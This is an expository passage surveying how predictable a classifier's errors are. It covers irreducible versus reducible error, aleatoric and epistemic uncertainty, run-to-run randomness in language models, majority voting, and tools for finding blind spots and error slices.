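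These accounts make it easy to see how children with identical records can get different grades, but they don't show how much knowing about each event would have improved a model's predictions. Families were explaining outcomes they already knew, and other children may have lost a parent or worked in a basement without their grades falling. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

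The study also doesn't show how much of the remaining squared error is irreducible. With 12,942 features, probably no two children have the same record, so nobody can observe how much grades vary among children with identical records. Learning error could be large too. Even if every feature had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 children.

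Collecting data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Adding more features would reduce the irreducible error, but it could increase the learning error because the model would have more to learn from the same number of children. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal for predictions of this kind, except where the time gap is very short or a past value of the outcome is a good guide to the next one. However, they studied only one outcome, and they can't say whether a simpler target, such as whether a child is failing, would be easier to predict.

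### What counts as irreducible

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that an outcome may be hard to predict with one set of features and easy with another. Researchers have begun to use administrative records and even children's autobiographical essays, and advances in biology have only recently made it practical to measure chemical changes that affect how genes work. Yan and Rahal worry that words like "unpredictable" could lead policymakers to give up on predictions that might later help people.

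They divide the error into four parts, which come from missing or badly measured features, a badly measured outcome, the model, and randomness that no research could remove (ε). Much of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible belongs in the first part, because a better survey could have asked about Lola's neighbours or offered Hennessey a fifth answer. The children reported their own grades, so some of the error may also come from how the outcome was measured, much like label noise.

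The two papers disagree more about the meaning of "irreducible error" than about the facts. Lundberg and colleagues say that the task determines irreducible error and that adding features changes the task. Their definition describes what a user can expect from the data she has. Yan and Rahal's ε would be a more fundamental limit, but they acknowledge that nobody can measure it, because nobody can know that all other errors are gone.

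Better measurement also can't record an event that hasn't happened yet. Medical records might have shown that Bella's father was at risk, but a survey when she was 9 could not have recorded his later death. Yan and Rahal accept that the time gap matters, since it is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than in the third one from now.

Bansal and colleagues call this cause "inherent stochasticity in the outcome being predicted", but the phrase also has to cover missing features and interactions that the model has not learnt. A doctor can predict the errors from some of these causes but not others. Suppose a medicine is dangerous only for patients with kidney disease. If the record lists both the medicine and the disease but the classifier has not learnt the connection, its mistakes are learning error, and a doctor who knows the connection can predict them. If the record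 omits the disease, the same mistakes are outcome noise for the classifier, but the doctor can still predict them if the patient tells her about it. If no one could have known of any difference between two patients, she can't predict which of them the classifier will get wrong.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often describe these differences with two terms from philosophy. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A widely used survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), quotes the example of a weather forecaster. She may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or she may say 20 percent while having too little data to trust that figure. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the first case and mostly epistemic in the second. The survey equates epistemic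 uncertainty with reducible uncertainty.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty breaks down even in simple cases. A model might have narrowed the possible explanations to two, one in which a patient is certain to return and one in which the patient is certain to stay home. By one common measure, its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible because the two explanations give opposite predictions. By another, it is close to zero because only two explanations are left. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. If a developer fits a straight line to a curved pattern, some error remains however much data she collects. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others disagree because a curve could.

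Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two ranked cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A developer who relied on such an estimate might dismiss an error as noise when a better model would fix it.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They instead define a model's uncertainty as the expected loss from its best decision, and the reducible part as the expected fall in that loss with new data, both calculated from the model's own probabilities. If every error counts as a loss of 1, a model that gives a patient a 30 percent chance of returning has an expected loss of 0.3. This equals the true error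 rate only if the 30 percent is correct. On this view, a developer should report how often the model is wrong and how much a given amount of new data would help, rather than just call an error unpredictable.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its usual definition as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove. His example works like a factory with two machines. The old one makes defective parts half the time, at random. The new one makes either only good parts or only defective ones, depending on a hidden switch. If all the training data comes from the old machine, a million more cases won't help predict what the new one makes, but a single part from the new machine will show which kind it makes. This uncertainty comes entirely from not knowing the switch's setting, so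 the usual measure counts it as epistemic, yet more of the same data can't reduce it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only data from another source can remove.

Other researchers keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but require the set-up to be specified. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes a 2026 defence of the distinction by Sale and others. They hold that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, depending on whether the developer can change the data, the features or the type of model. Alamri and colleagues agree that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a particular resource. In their experiments, networks with one or two hidden units, the small components that combine a network's inputs, were more uncertain than the data warranted.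 More data did not fix this, so it looked like noise, but larger networks removed it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that which uncertainty can be reduced depends on what counts as knowledge.

This position fits the definition of a stochastic error boundary, which already depends on the observer. A developer who calls an error unpredictable would have to add "from these features, with this model and this much data", and remember that this list may omit something important. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber seals failed on a cold morning. The engineers' analysis gave too little weight to how the seals behaved at temperatures outside the range of their data, and a more precise estimate of the noise within that range would not have warned them.

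Physicists have a reason to think that some uncertainty does not depend on the set-up. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept that a die roll is random only for someone who doesn't track the die's exact motion. But in standard quantum mechanics, no additional information would reveal when a radioactive atom will decay, so no observer can predict the error in a forecast of that moment. For hospital readmission, this means only that the Bayes error might stay above zero even with perfect records. How far above zero would depend on how much quantum events affect patients' health, which physics alone doesn't settle.

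For a single decision, the source of the uncertainty may not matter. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that a probability always expresses someone's degree of belief, even when the cause is pure chance. A doctor who knows only that 30 percent of patients like hers return to the hospital should put her patient's chance at 30 percent, whether the outcome depends on quantum events or on something missing from the record. But a hospital considering a new blood test needs to know the source, because the test can prevent errors only if it measures something that affects who returns.

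## Randomness in the classifier itself

Identical patients can have different outcomes, and a classifier can also give different answers about the same patient. Bansal and colleagues treat the classifier as a fixed function, so none of the three causes they listed covers this variation in its answers.

Suppose two classifiers are each right about 80 percent of 1,000 patients. The first gives the same answers every time it runs, so it is always wrong about the same 200 patients. A doctor who could see the relevant features might learn to recognise them. The second has an 80 percent chance of being right about each patient every time it runs, so nobody can know in advance which patients it will get wrong, however much they know about the patients.

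This kind of randomness is easier to measure than outcome noise because a hospital can run a classifier twice on the same record but cannot repeat a patient's discharge. With two classes, two runs of the first classifier always agree, while two runs of the second disagree on about 32 percent of patients (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

### Retraining with another seed

Training usually involves random numbers, for instance to set a neural network's starting weights. A number called the seed determines these numbers, so developers can repeat a training run exactly or change only the seed. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* describes 1,000 networks for medical images, 50 for each of 20 combinations of task and network design. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

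A cautious statistical test found only two of the 1,000 networks less accurate than the best network in their group, although a more sensitive test found many others. The share of pictures on which the 50 networks in a group did not all agree ranged from 1.2 percent, for one design on blood cells, to 50 percent, for another on breast ultrasound. On some of the pictures where all 50 agreed, they gave the same wrong answer.

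A developer can also estimate how often such a network is wrong, without any labels, by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree. Suppose that for each patient in a group, 70 percent of the networks predict readmission, and that 70 percent of the patients are readmitted. A randomly chosen network is then wrong for 42 percent of the patients (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and two randomly chosen networks disagree on the same share (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The estimate is too low if the networks share mistakes, as they did on chest X-rays.

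Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training data instead. They trained 100 logistic regressions on different random samples from COMPAS, a collection of records used to predict who will reoffend. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. To measure this, the researchers use self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen models agree about a case. If B₀ of B models predict one class and B₁ predict the other, it is

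1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about one half when they split evenly. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the people in the COMPAS test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, the value for a split of roughly 82 to 18. Nearly a quarter had a value close to one half, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which records happened to be in the training sample.

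As long as a hospital keeps using the same one of these models, the model makes the same errors, and a doctor can learn them like any others. But retraining the model brings in randomness again, which can change the errors. Randomness also limits how well anyone can predict errors from the training method alone, because the method doesn't determine the answer in cases where models trained the same way disagree.

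### Sampling, wording and arithmetic

A language model can give different answers to the same question without being retrained. It computes a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so its reasoning and conclusion can vary between runs. A developer can instead make the model always pick the most probable word, which makes its answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If the answer is a single word and the model would have given a particular wrong word in 60 percent of runs, it now gives that word every time.

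Answers can also change with the wording of a question or the order of its options. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that reversing the options in a survey question about attention to politics lowered the share of people who chose a particular option by about 4.4 percentage points. The share moved by half a point or less for models from OpenAI and Qwen, but fell by about 10.6 points for one from Mistral. On another set of questions, about values, eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase, while people did so about 85 percent of the time. These questions are matters of opinion, so the results measure how often answers change rather than how often they are wrong.

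Strictly speaking, rewording a question changes the input, so it isn't randomness. But a user who considers two wordings the same question may see the model get one right and the other wrong for no visible reason. For her, this is a form of representation mismatch.

Even the computer's arithmetic can change a classifier's answer. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down each time. Adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

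In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how often such differences change a decision. They gave a small language model 204,204 records and used it to classify people's income, employment, mortgage applications and readmission to hospital within 30 days. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, the model's decisions on three different graphics chips all matched those of a more precise reference. A faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, with only about 22 changed on both. All the changed decisions were close to the threshold.

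An 8-bit version, which also rounds the model's weights, changed many more decisions, up to 4.1 percent for readmission, a task on which the model was little better than guessing (AUC 0.55). Each set-up gave the same decisions when the researchers ran it again, so an engineer who knew the chip and the software could have reproduced every change. A doctor whose hospital had just replaced its computers would see only that the recommendations had changed for a few patients near the threshold.

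### Bias and variance

If a model's answers vary, some of its errors will disappear on a second run and others will recur. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the share of each kind. They used the formula

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The full formula has a third term for outcome noise, which they assumed to be zero. Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance across retrained copies of a model, but Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied its prompts and random samples.

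In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model is right in 70 percent of runs, its average score is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which add up to the error rate of 0.30. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total "error-incoherence", which here is 0.21/0.30 = 70 percent. For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the total error. With this scoring, the result is the probability that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if the model tried the same question again.

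They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they usually used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each set. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks were GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), MMLU, SWE-bench (which asks models to repair real software) and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would react to being switched off.

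Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in all these settings. Because models reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half was much more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy, and it slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

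Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and that trend was noisy. The Llama 3 family showed no such rise. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so incoherence rose.

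Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the errors would be harder to predict, because users could not learn a fixed pattern.

### The dispute over the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that a model can get the highest possible incoherence score while hardly ever changing its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on made-up sets of nine answers to a question with three options. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the results from the simpler right-or-wrong version.

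| Right answers | Wrong answers, by option | Incoherence, logarithmic version | Incoherence, right-or-wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.997 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.940 | 0.33 |

The first model is right eight times out of nine, but it scores as completely incoherent, more so than a model that spreads its answers evenly over the options. This happens because of how the logarithmic version calculates the average answer. When a model answers with a single letter, every other letter gets a probability of almost zero, which has a very large negative logarithm. The letter the model chooses most often has the fewest of these large negative values, so it gets nearly all the probability in the average. If that letter is right, the bias is practically zero and all the error counts as variance, even if the model rarely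 chooses another letter.

For a set of questions, the score is then roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of them and is right eight times out of ten on the rest. Of its 1,000 answers, 100 differ from its most common answer and 600 are wrong, so its score is 17 percent. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to 10 questions and is right nine times out of ten on the other 90. Of its 1,000 answers, 90 differ from its most common answer but only 190 are wrong, so its score is 47 percent.

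Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question differ and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell on GPQA.

The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models may change their answers less often overall, while a larger share of the errors they still make are ones that another run would correct. In the example, the right-or-wrong version of the score also rises, from 13 to 43 percent, because the larger model no longer makes most of the errors that the smaller one always repeats. The higher score does not show that the larger model is more erratic.

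Graham and colleagues also point out that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems and asked each one 20 times. A language model then grouped the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The questions had clear answers by design, so models may be less consistent on harder ones.

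This criticism weakens the finding about longer reasoning less than the finding about size. Graham and colleagues did not re-measure the effect of longer reasoning, and the flaw they identified would tend to hide it. The flawed incoherence score is higher when a model's usual answer is right, so the flaw would tend to lower the score on the questions where models reasoned longest, because they were less accurate on those. The score rose anyway. The same pattern appeared in the coding tests and with a measure based on squared errors, and the variance itself grew, not just its share of the error. It is unclear whether longer reasoning makes the answers vary more or whether models reason longer in runs where their answers are already uncertain.

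### Repeats and close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. The test includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions.

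The five best models were right about 97 percent of the time on a single try. On average, they passed 85.8 percent of question families when passing required answering every question correctly on all four tries. If each of the 16 answers in a family had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, only 61 percent of families would pass. If instead 3 percent of the questions were always answered wrong and the rest always right, at least 88 percent would pass. The actual result is much closer to 88 percent, so these models' errors tended to recur on the same questions.

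Models with similar accuracy can differ in how consistently they repeat their errors. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2 percent of single tries and would fail four tries in a row on 2.1 percent of questions. For GPT-6.2 Sol, the figures were 2.7 and 1.6 percent. So after one wrong answer, Astra would also get the next three tries wrong about 95 percent of the time, and Sol about 60 percent. A user who asked everything twice would catch more of Sol's errors than of Astra's. These estimates are rough because each model's errors amount to only 12 to 15 questions.

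Errors recurred much less across the related questions in a family. A model that failed one was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and in most families with any failure, the best 12 models failed on just one of the four. But different models often failed on the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. A user who thought the four questions were alike could not have predicted this without seeing other models' answers.

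### Majority voting

If a model's answers vary, a developer can run it several times and use the most common answer. Suppose a question has two options and each run independently has a probability p of being right. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This is about 84 percent when p is 70 percent, and about 32 percent when p is 40 percent. Voting therefore helps on questions that the model usually gets right and does harm on those it usually gets wrong. (With more than two options, an answer that appears in 40 percent of runs may still be the most common, and voting then helps.)

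Suppose half the questions are of each kind. The last column of the table shows how often an observer who can tell the two kinds apart would misjudge whether the model's answer is right.

| Runs per question | Errors when p is 70% | Errors when p is 40% | Errors overall | Observer mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 42% | 24% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 98% | 49% | 1% |

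Voting over 101 runs produces more errors than a single run, but the errors are more regular, and the observer can predict nearly all of them.

Hägele and colleagues found much the same when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. The variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. They note that averaging is often impractical for a program that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

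A more cautious system answers only when all the runs agree. With five runs, it would answer a question of the first kind 17 percent of the time and be right in about 99 percent of those cases. It would answer a question of the second kind 9 percent of the time and be wrong in 88 percent of those cases. Agreement is therefore a poor sign of correctness on questions the model tends to get wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* applied this rule to groups of separately trained networks. The answers they gave were more accurate, but the networks still agreed on some wrong diagnoses of chest X-rays.

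Voting can't remove outcome noise either. If 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them return to hospital, a classifier that predicts a return at random in 30 percent of its runs makes about 42 errors in a single run and about 37 with a vote of five. With more runs, the vote almost always predicts that no one will return, and the number of errors approaches 30, the fewest possible with those records.

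## Finding which source lies behind an error

A developer can rerun a classifier on the same case to see whether its own randomness caused an error. If the answer never changes, the cause is harder to find, because a single wrong prediction looks the same whether the model ignored something it could have learnt, a doctor using the classifier can't see what separates its errors from its right answers, or the outcome was partly chance.

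### Noise and hidden information

Over many cases, the doctor's uncertainty about errors splits into two parts. As before, let E be 1 when the classifier errs and 0 when it is right, and let Z be what the observer sees. Let X be everything that either she or the classifier could see, including Z. Among cases that look the same to her,

Var(E | Z) = average of Var(E | X) + variance of P(E = 1 | X),

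where the average and the variance on the right both run over those cases. The variance of a yes-or-no quantity with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. The average is noise, the uncertainty that would remain if she saw everything in X. The last term measures how much the risk of error differs among cases she can't tell apart, so it is the part that her features hide.

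For example, a model that has learnt only the age rule predicts that 100 young patients with low blood pressure will all stay home. In 60 of the patients, a laboratory value has been rising for weeks. The hospital's records contain this trend, but the doctor's screen doesn't show it and the model doesn't use it. Of the patients with the trend, 90 percent return to hospital, compared with 10 percent of the others. The model is therefore wrong about 54 + 4 = 58 patients.

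For the doctor, the variance is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. The noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both groups. The hidden part is

0.6 × (0.90 − 0.58)² + 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.58)² = 0.1536,

and the two parts add up to 0.2436. About 63 percent of her uncertainty comes from not seeing the trend. Her best guess, that the model is wrong about everyone in the group, fails for 42 patients. If she could see the trend, her best guess would fail for only 10.

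The 0.09 counts as noise only relative to X. A new blood test could turn part of the 0.09 into hidden information for any doctor who didn't see the result.

### Why the shares of blame do not add up

The hidden part of the doctor's uncertainty depends on the model's predictions as well as on what she can see, so we can't attribute 63 percent of her uncertainty to mismatch and the rest to noise. If the developer retrained the model to predict a return for patients with the trend, it would be wrong about 10 percent of each group. The hidden part would then vanish, although the doctor still couldn't see the trend. The table gives her uncertainty in each situation.

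| | Doctor can't see the trend | Doctor sees the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the trend | 0.2436 | 0.09 |
| Model uses the trend | 0.09 | 0.09 |

How much of the 0.1536 is attributed to simplification and how much to mismatch depends on what the investigator holds fixed. The errors look random only when the model ignores the trend and the doctor can't see it. An investigator who improves the model and keeps the doctor's screen as it is will therefore correctly attribute the whole amount to simplification, while one who improves the screen and keeps the model will correctly attribute it all to mismatch.

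The two remedies still differ in practice. Retraining cuts the model's errors from 58 to 10 no matter who uses it, while adding the trend to the screen leaves all 58 errors in place and relies on the doctor to override the model.

### Estimating what is hidden

An investigator can show that the doctor is missing information without knowing what it is. Suppose she has no record of the trend but knows which of two equally sized wards each patient was on. The trend is present in 80 percent of the patients on the first ward and 40 percent on the second, and the model's error rates are 74 percent on the first and 42 percent on the second. Each error rate differs from the average by 16 points, so at least 0.16² = 0.0256 of the doctor's uncertainty comes from missing information. A better way of dividing the patients would raise this lower bound towards the true value of 0.1536. With few patients,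 she would first have to allow for chance differences between the wards.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) develops this idea for an observer who sees only a classifier's confidence score. Cases with the same score can have different true probabilities, and the paper calls the resulting loss the grouping loss. A perfectly calibrated classifier can still have a large grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this measure to right and wrong answers from language models, and gets a lower bound on the loss from how much error rates vary across subgroups with equal confidence.

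### Meek's four types of error

A developer who sees a large hidden part knows that there is something to find, but not what to change. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, sorts errors by the fault that produced them.

| Type | Fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | A training label is wrong | A person checks the label |
| Learner | A model that fits the training cases exists, but the algorithm doesn't choose it | Vary the regularisation |
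| Representation | No model the algorithm can learn fits the training cases | Inspect a minimal set of conflicting cases |
| Boundary | The training set lacks a case that would have corrected the model | Add the case and retrain |

When a classifier is wrong about a new patient, the developer can add him to the training set with the right label and retrain. If the new classifier gets every training case right, including his, this was a boundary error, and more cases of the same kind would help. If it still gets any wrong, the developer can weaken the penalty for complexity, and if the error then disappears, it came from the penalty.

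Meek calls an algorithm consistent if it fits all the training cases whenever any of its models can, and proves that consistent algorithms make no learner errors. Logistic regression without a penalty is consistent, and so is copying the label of the nearest case. If a consistent algorithm still gets a training case wrong, either a label is wrong or the representation is inadequate. The representation may lack a feature, or the models may be too limited to combine the features it has.

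To find which source lies behind an error, a person has to look at the cases. Meek proposes showing her an invalidation set, the smallest set of training cases that the algorithm can't fit. For the nearest-case method, two cases are enough. If the only feature is age, they might be two 40-year-olds, only one of whom returned to hospital. She checks both labels, finds them correct, notices that the patient who returned had a blood pressure of 85, and adds blood pressure as a feature.

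A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If no linear classifier can fit a training set, this can be shown with at most two more cases than there are features. For example, suppose patients return if they have exactly one of two conditions. A linear classifier can fit patients with any three of the four possible combinations, but not all four. The readmission model of Bayati and colleagues has 253 features, so showing this could require up to 255 of the 793 training cases, which is a lot to read.

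### Wrong labels and missing features

No program can do the person's part of this work in general. Meek argues this with an example of two objects, one labelled 1 and the other 0, and a learner with no features to separate them. Either every object should be labelled 1 and the second label is a mistake, or both labels are right and the objects differ in a feature the learner lacks, with a value of 5 for the first and 7 for the second. The training data are identical in both cases, so a program can't use them to determine which is true.

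Chance could also explain the same data, but Meek's scheme excludes it by assuming that each object has one correct label. If two patients with identical records have different outcomes, the scheme attributes the difference to a missing feature, even if nobody could ever have measured one. A developer who followed the scheme literally might keep looking for features that don't exist.

The retraining test is also not very informative for algorithms that can memorise. A large neural network can fit even random labels, so it will usually fit the added patient, whether his outcome followed a pattern or was due to chance. The test would then count nearly all errors on new cases as boundary errors. A more informative test would check whether adding him also corrects the predictions for similar patients.

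### Inferring blind spots from behaviour

Meek's tests require the training data and the algorithm. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) try to infer from the behaviour of an actor, either a program or a person, what that actor can't see. The method assumes that the observer knows the true situation, the best action in it and which actions were errors.

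Suppose an agent is meant to collect green objects and leave red ones. It meets ten of each, wrongly collects nine of the red ones and wrongly leaves one of the green ones. One explanation is that it can't see colour, treats everything as green and slips 10 percent of the time. Another is that it sees colour but acts at random. The first explanation makes this record about 1,600 times as likely as the second does. If the agent had instead been wrong about six red objects and four green ones, the best-fitting colour-blind explanation, with slips 40 percent of the time, would make the record only about 1.5 times as likely as random action would. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent makes many random mistakes, it may be impossible to tell from its behaviour whether it also has a blind spot.

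The researchers tested the method on people who had to prepare 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. Of the 2,420 recorded actions, about 7 percent were mistakes with salt or sugar and 17 percent were other mistakes, such as forgetting an ingredient. The method identified exactly the right two hidden ingredients about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for a random guess. It did much worse when the researchers made it assume that people almost never slip, because it then attributed ordinary forgetfulness to additional blind spots.

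*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies where an unseen feature will cause trouble. Its example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. On the road, the car cannot tell a street with an ambulance from any other street, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. A situation as the car perceives it is a blind spot if the car's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look that way to it.

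Good outcomes therefore can't rule out a blind spot, however many there are, although a single bad one proves that a blind spot exists. If one such street in 100 has an ambulance, the car has about a 60 percent chance of driving down 50 of these streets without a mistake. The method uses visible clues, such as the size or colour of nearby vehicles, to recognise new blind spots, so it can't predict those that are unrelated to anything the car can detect.

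How well a program can predict blind spots also depends on where its evidence comes from. In one computer game, a player had to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit but could not tell them apart. A program that learned from an expert's judgements of randomly chosen situations predicted the player's blind spots with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. This score combines how many blind spots the program finds with how many of its warnings are right. The score fell to about 0.48 when the program learned from watching a strict expert play, or from the expert's corrections during play. A skilled player keeps away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain little evidence about what happens near bad fruit. Similarly, a hospital that never uses its classifier for children will have no record of how it fails on them.

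### What an explanation can supply

When a model has left out a group that someone can describe, a rule can explain its errors. For example, a developer can tell doctors that the model ignores blood pressure and will be wrong about patients under 70 whose pressure is below 100. This rule predicts errors, and anyone can test it on new patients. For a rare case that the model never learnt, the best explanation may be that the training set contained nothing similar.

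If the doctor can't see the feature that separates the errors from the right answers, the hospital can show it to her, for example by adding the laboratory trend to her screen. A feature with no name, such as a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, is harder to show, but a program could still display the pattern's strength as a number.

When the outcome is noisy, people can give only a probability before the event. Afterwards, someone can often say what happened. Families told Lundberg and colleagues in interviews that one patient had stopped taking his tablets and another had fallen on the stairs. Such an explanation may be true and still be useless for predicting the next error, because nobody could have known about the fall when the model made its prediction.

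If the classifier itself is random, a log may show exactly where a run went wrong, for instance at an unlikely word that changed its reasoning. This explains the error in that run, but the developer still can't predict whether the next run will fail, only what share of runs will.

A description can predict errors without explaining them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) distinguishes explanations of why a system produced an output from descriptions of what it tends to do. A user who is told that a system is usually wrong about hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks knows enough to avoid those errors, but a developer who wants to remove them also needs to know the cause.

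### Tools that describe groups of errors

Searching by hand for such descriptions is slow, so researchers have built tools that automatically look for error slices, groups of similar cases on which a model does worse than usual. *HiBug2* (2025) describes two main approaches. In one, a program groups the errors by similarity, and a person or another model then describes each group. In the other, a program tags every case with properties such as "night" or "crowded street" and then looks for combinations of tags with many errors. Some tools learn the groups from examples labelled by a person. In tests on classifying toxic comments, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a program needed few labelled examples if people labelled the cases where its predictions were least certain.

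With tabular data, a chart may be enough to find the source of an error. Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021), in *Beyond Average Performance*, plot a classifier's errors against one feature at a time. In their example, a model sorted 675 breast tumours into benign and malignant and made 16 errors. One feature was a score from 1 to 10 for the nucleoli, small bodies inside the cell nucleus. All three malignant tumours that the model called benign had a score of 1, which Torgo and colleagues treat as a red flag. But 426 tumours had that score, and the model was wrong about only 4 of them, or 1 percent. It was wrong about 6 of the 57 tumours with scores from 5 to 7. A doctor who checked only those 57 would find errors quickly but miss all three malignant tumours that the model called benign.

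Groups of pictures are harder to interpret. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs and describe where an object-recognition model did badly. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on new photographs matching it was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51 percent were correct. The figure was 73 percent for groups from a tool called Domino, 49 percent for groups from a tool called PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

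A clear theme did not make a description more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown fitted a student's description, it was correct 60 percent of the time, about the same as the overall rate for the two tools. Suppose a model misses 20 percent of giraffes, whether or not there is a fence in the picture. In 500 photographs of giraffes with fences, it misses about 100 of them. A tool that groups similar errors may show a user 20 of these, and she will naturally conclude that fences are the problem. To check, she would have to look at the other 400 photographs, where the model found the giraffe. The three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the two tools' groups.

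### Testing the descriptions

A rule that fits past errors may do so by chance, especially if a tool has tried many rules. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a check called JANUS. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions before looking at the errors. On one part of the data, JANUS compares the error rates of questions with and without each property, then does the same for decoys, which are copies of the properties with their values shuffled among the questions. To pass, a property must show a larger difference than the decoys could readily produce. On the rest of the data, the difference must also have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

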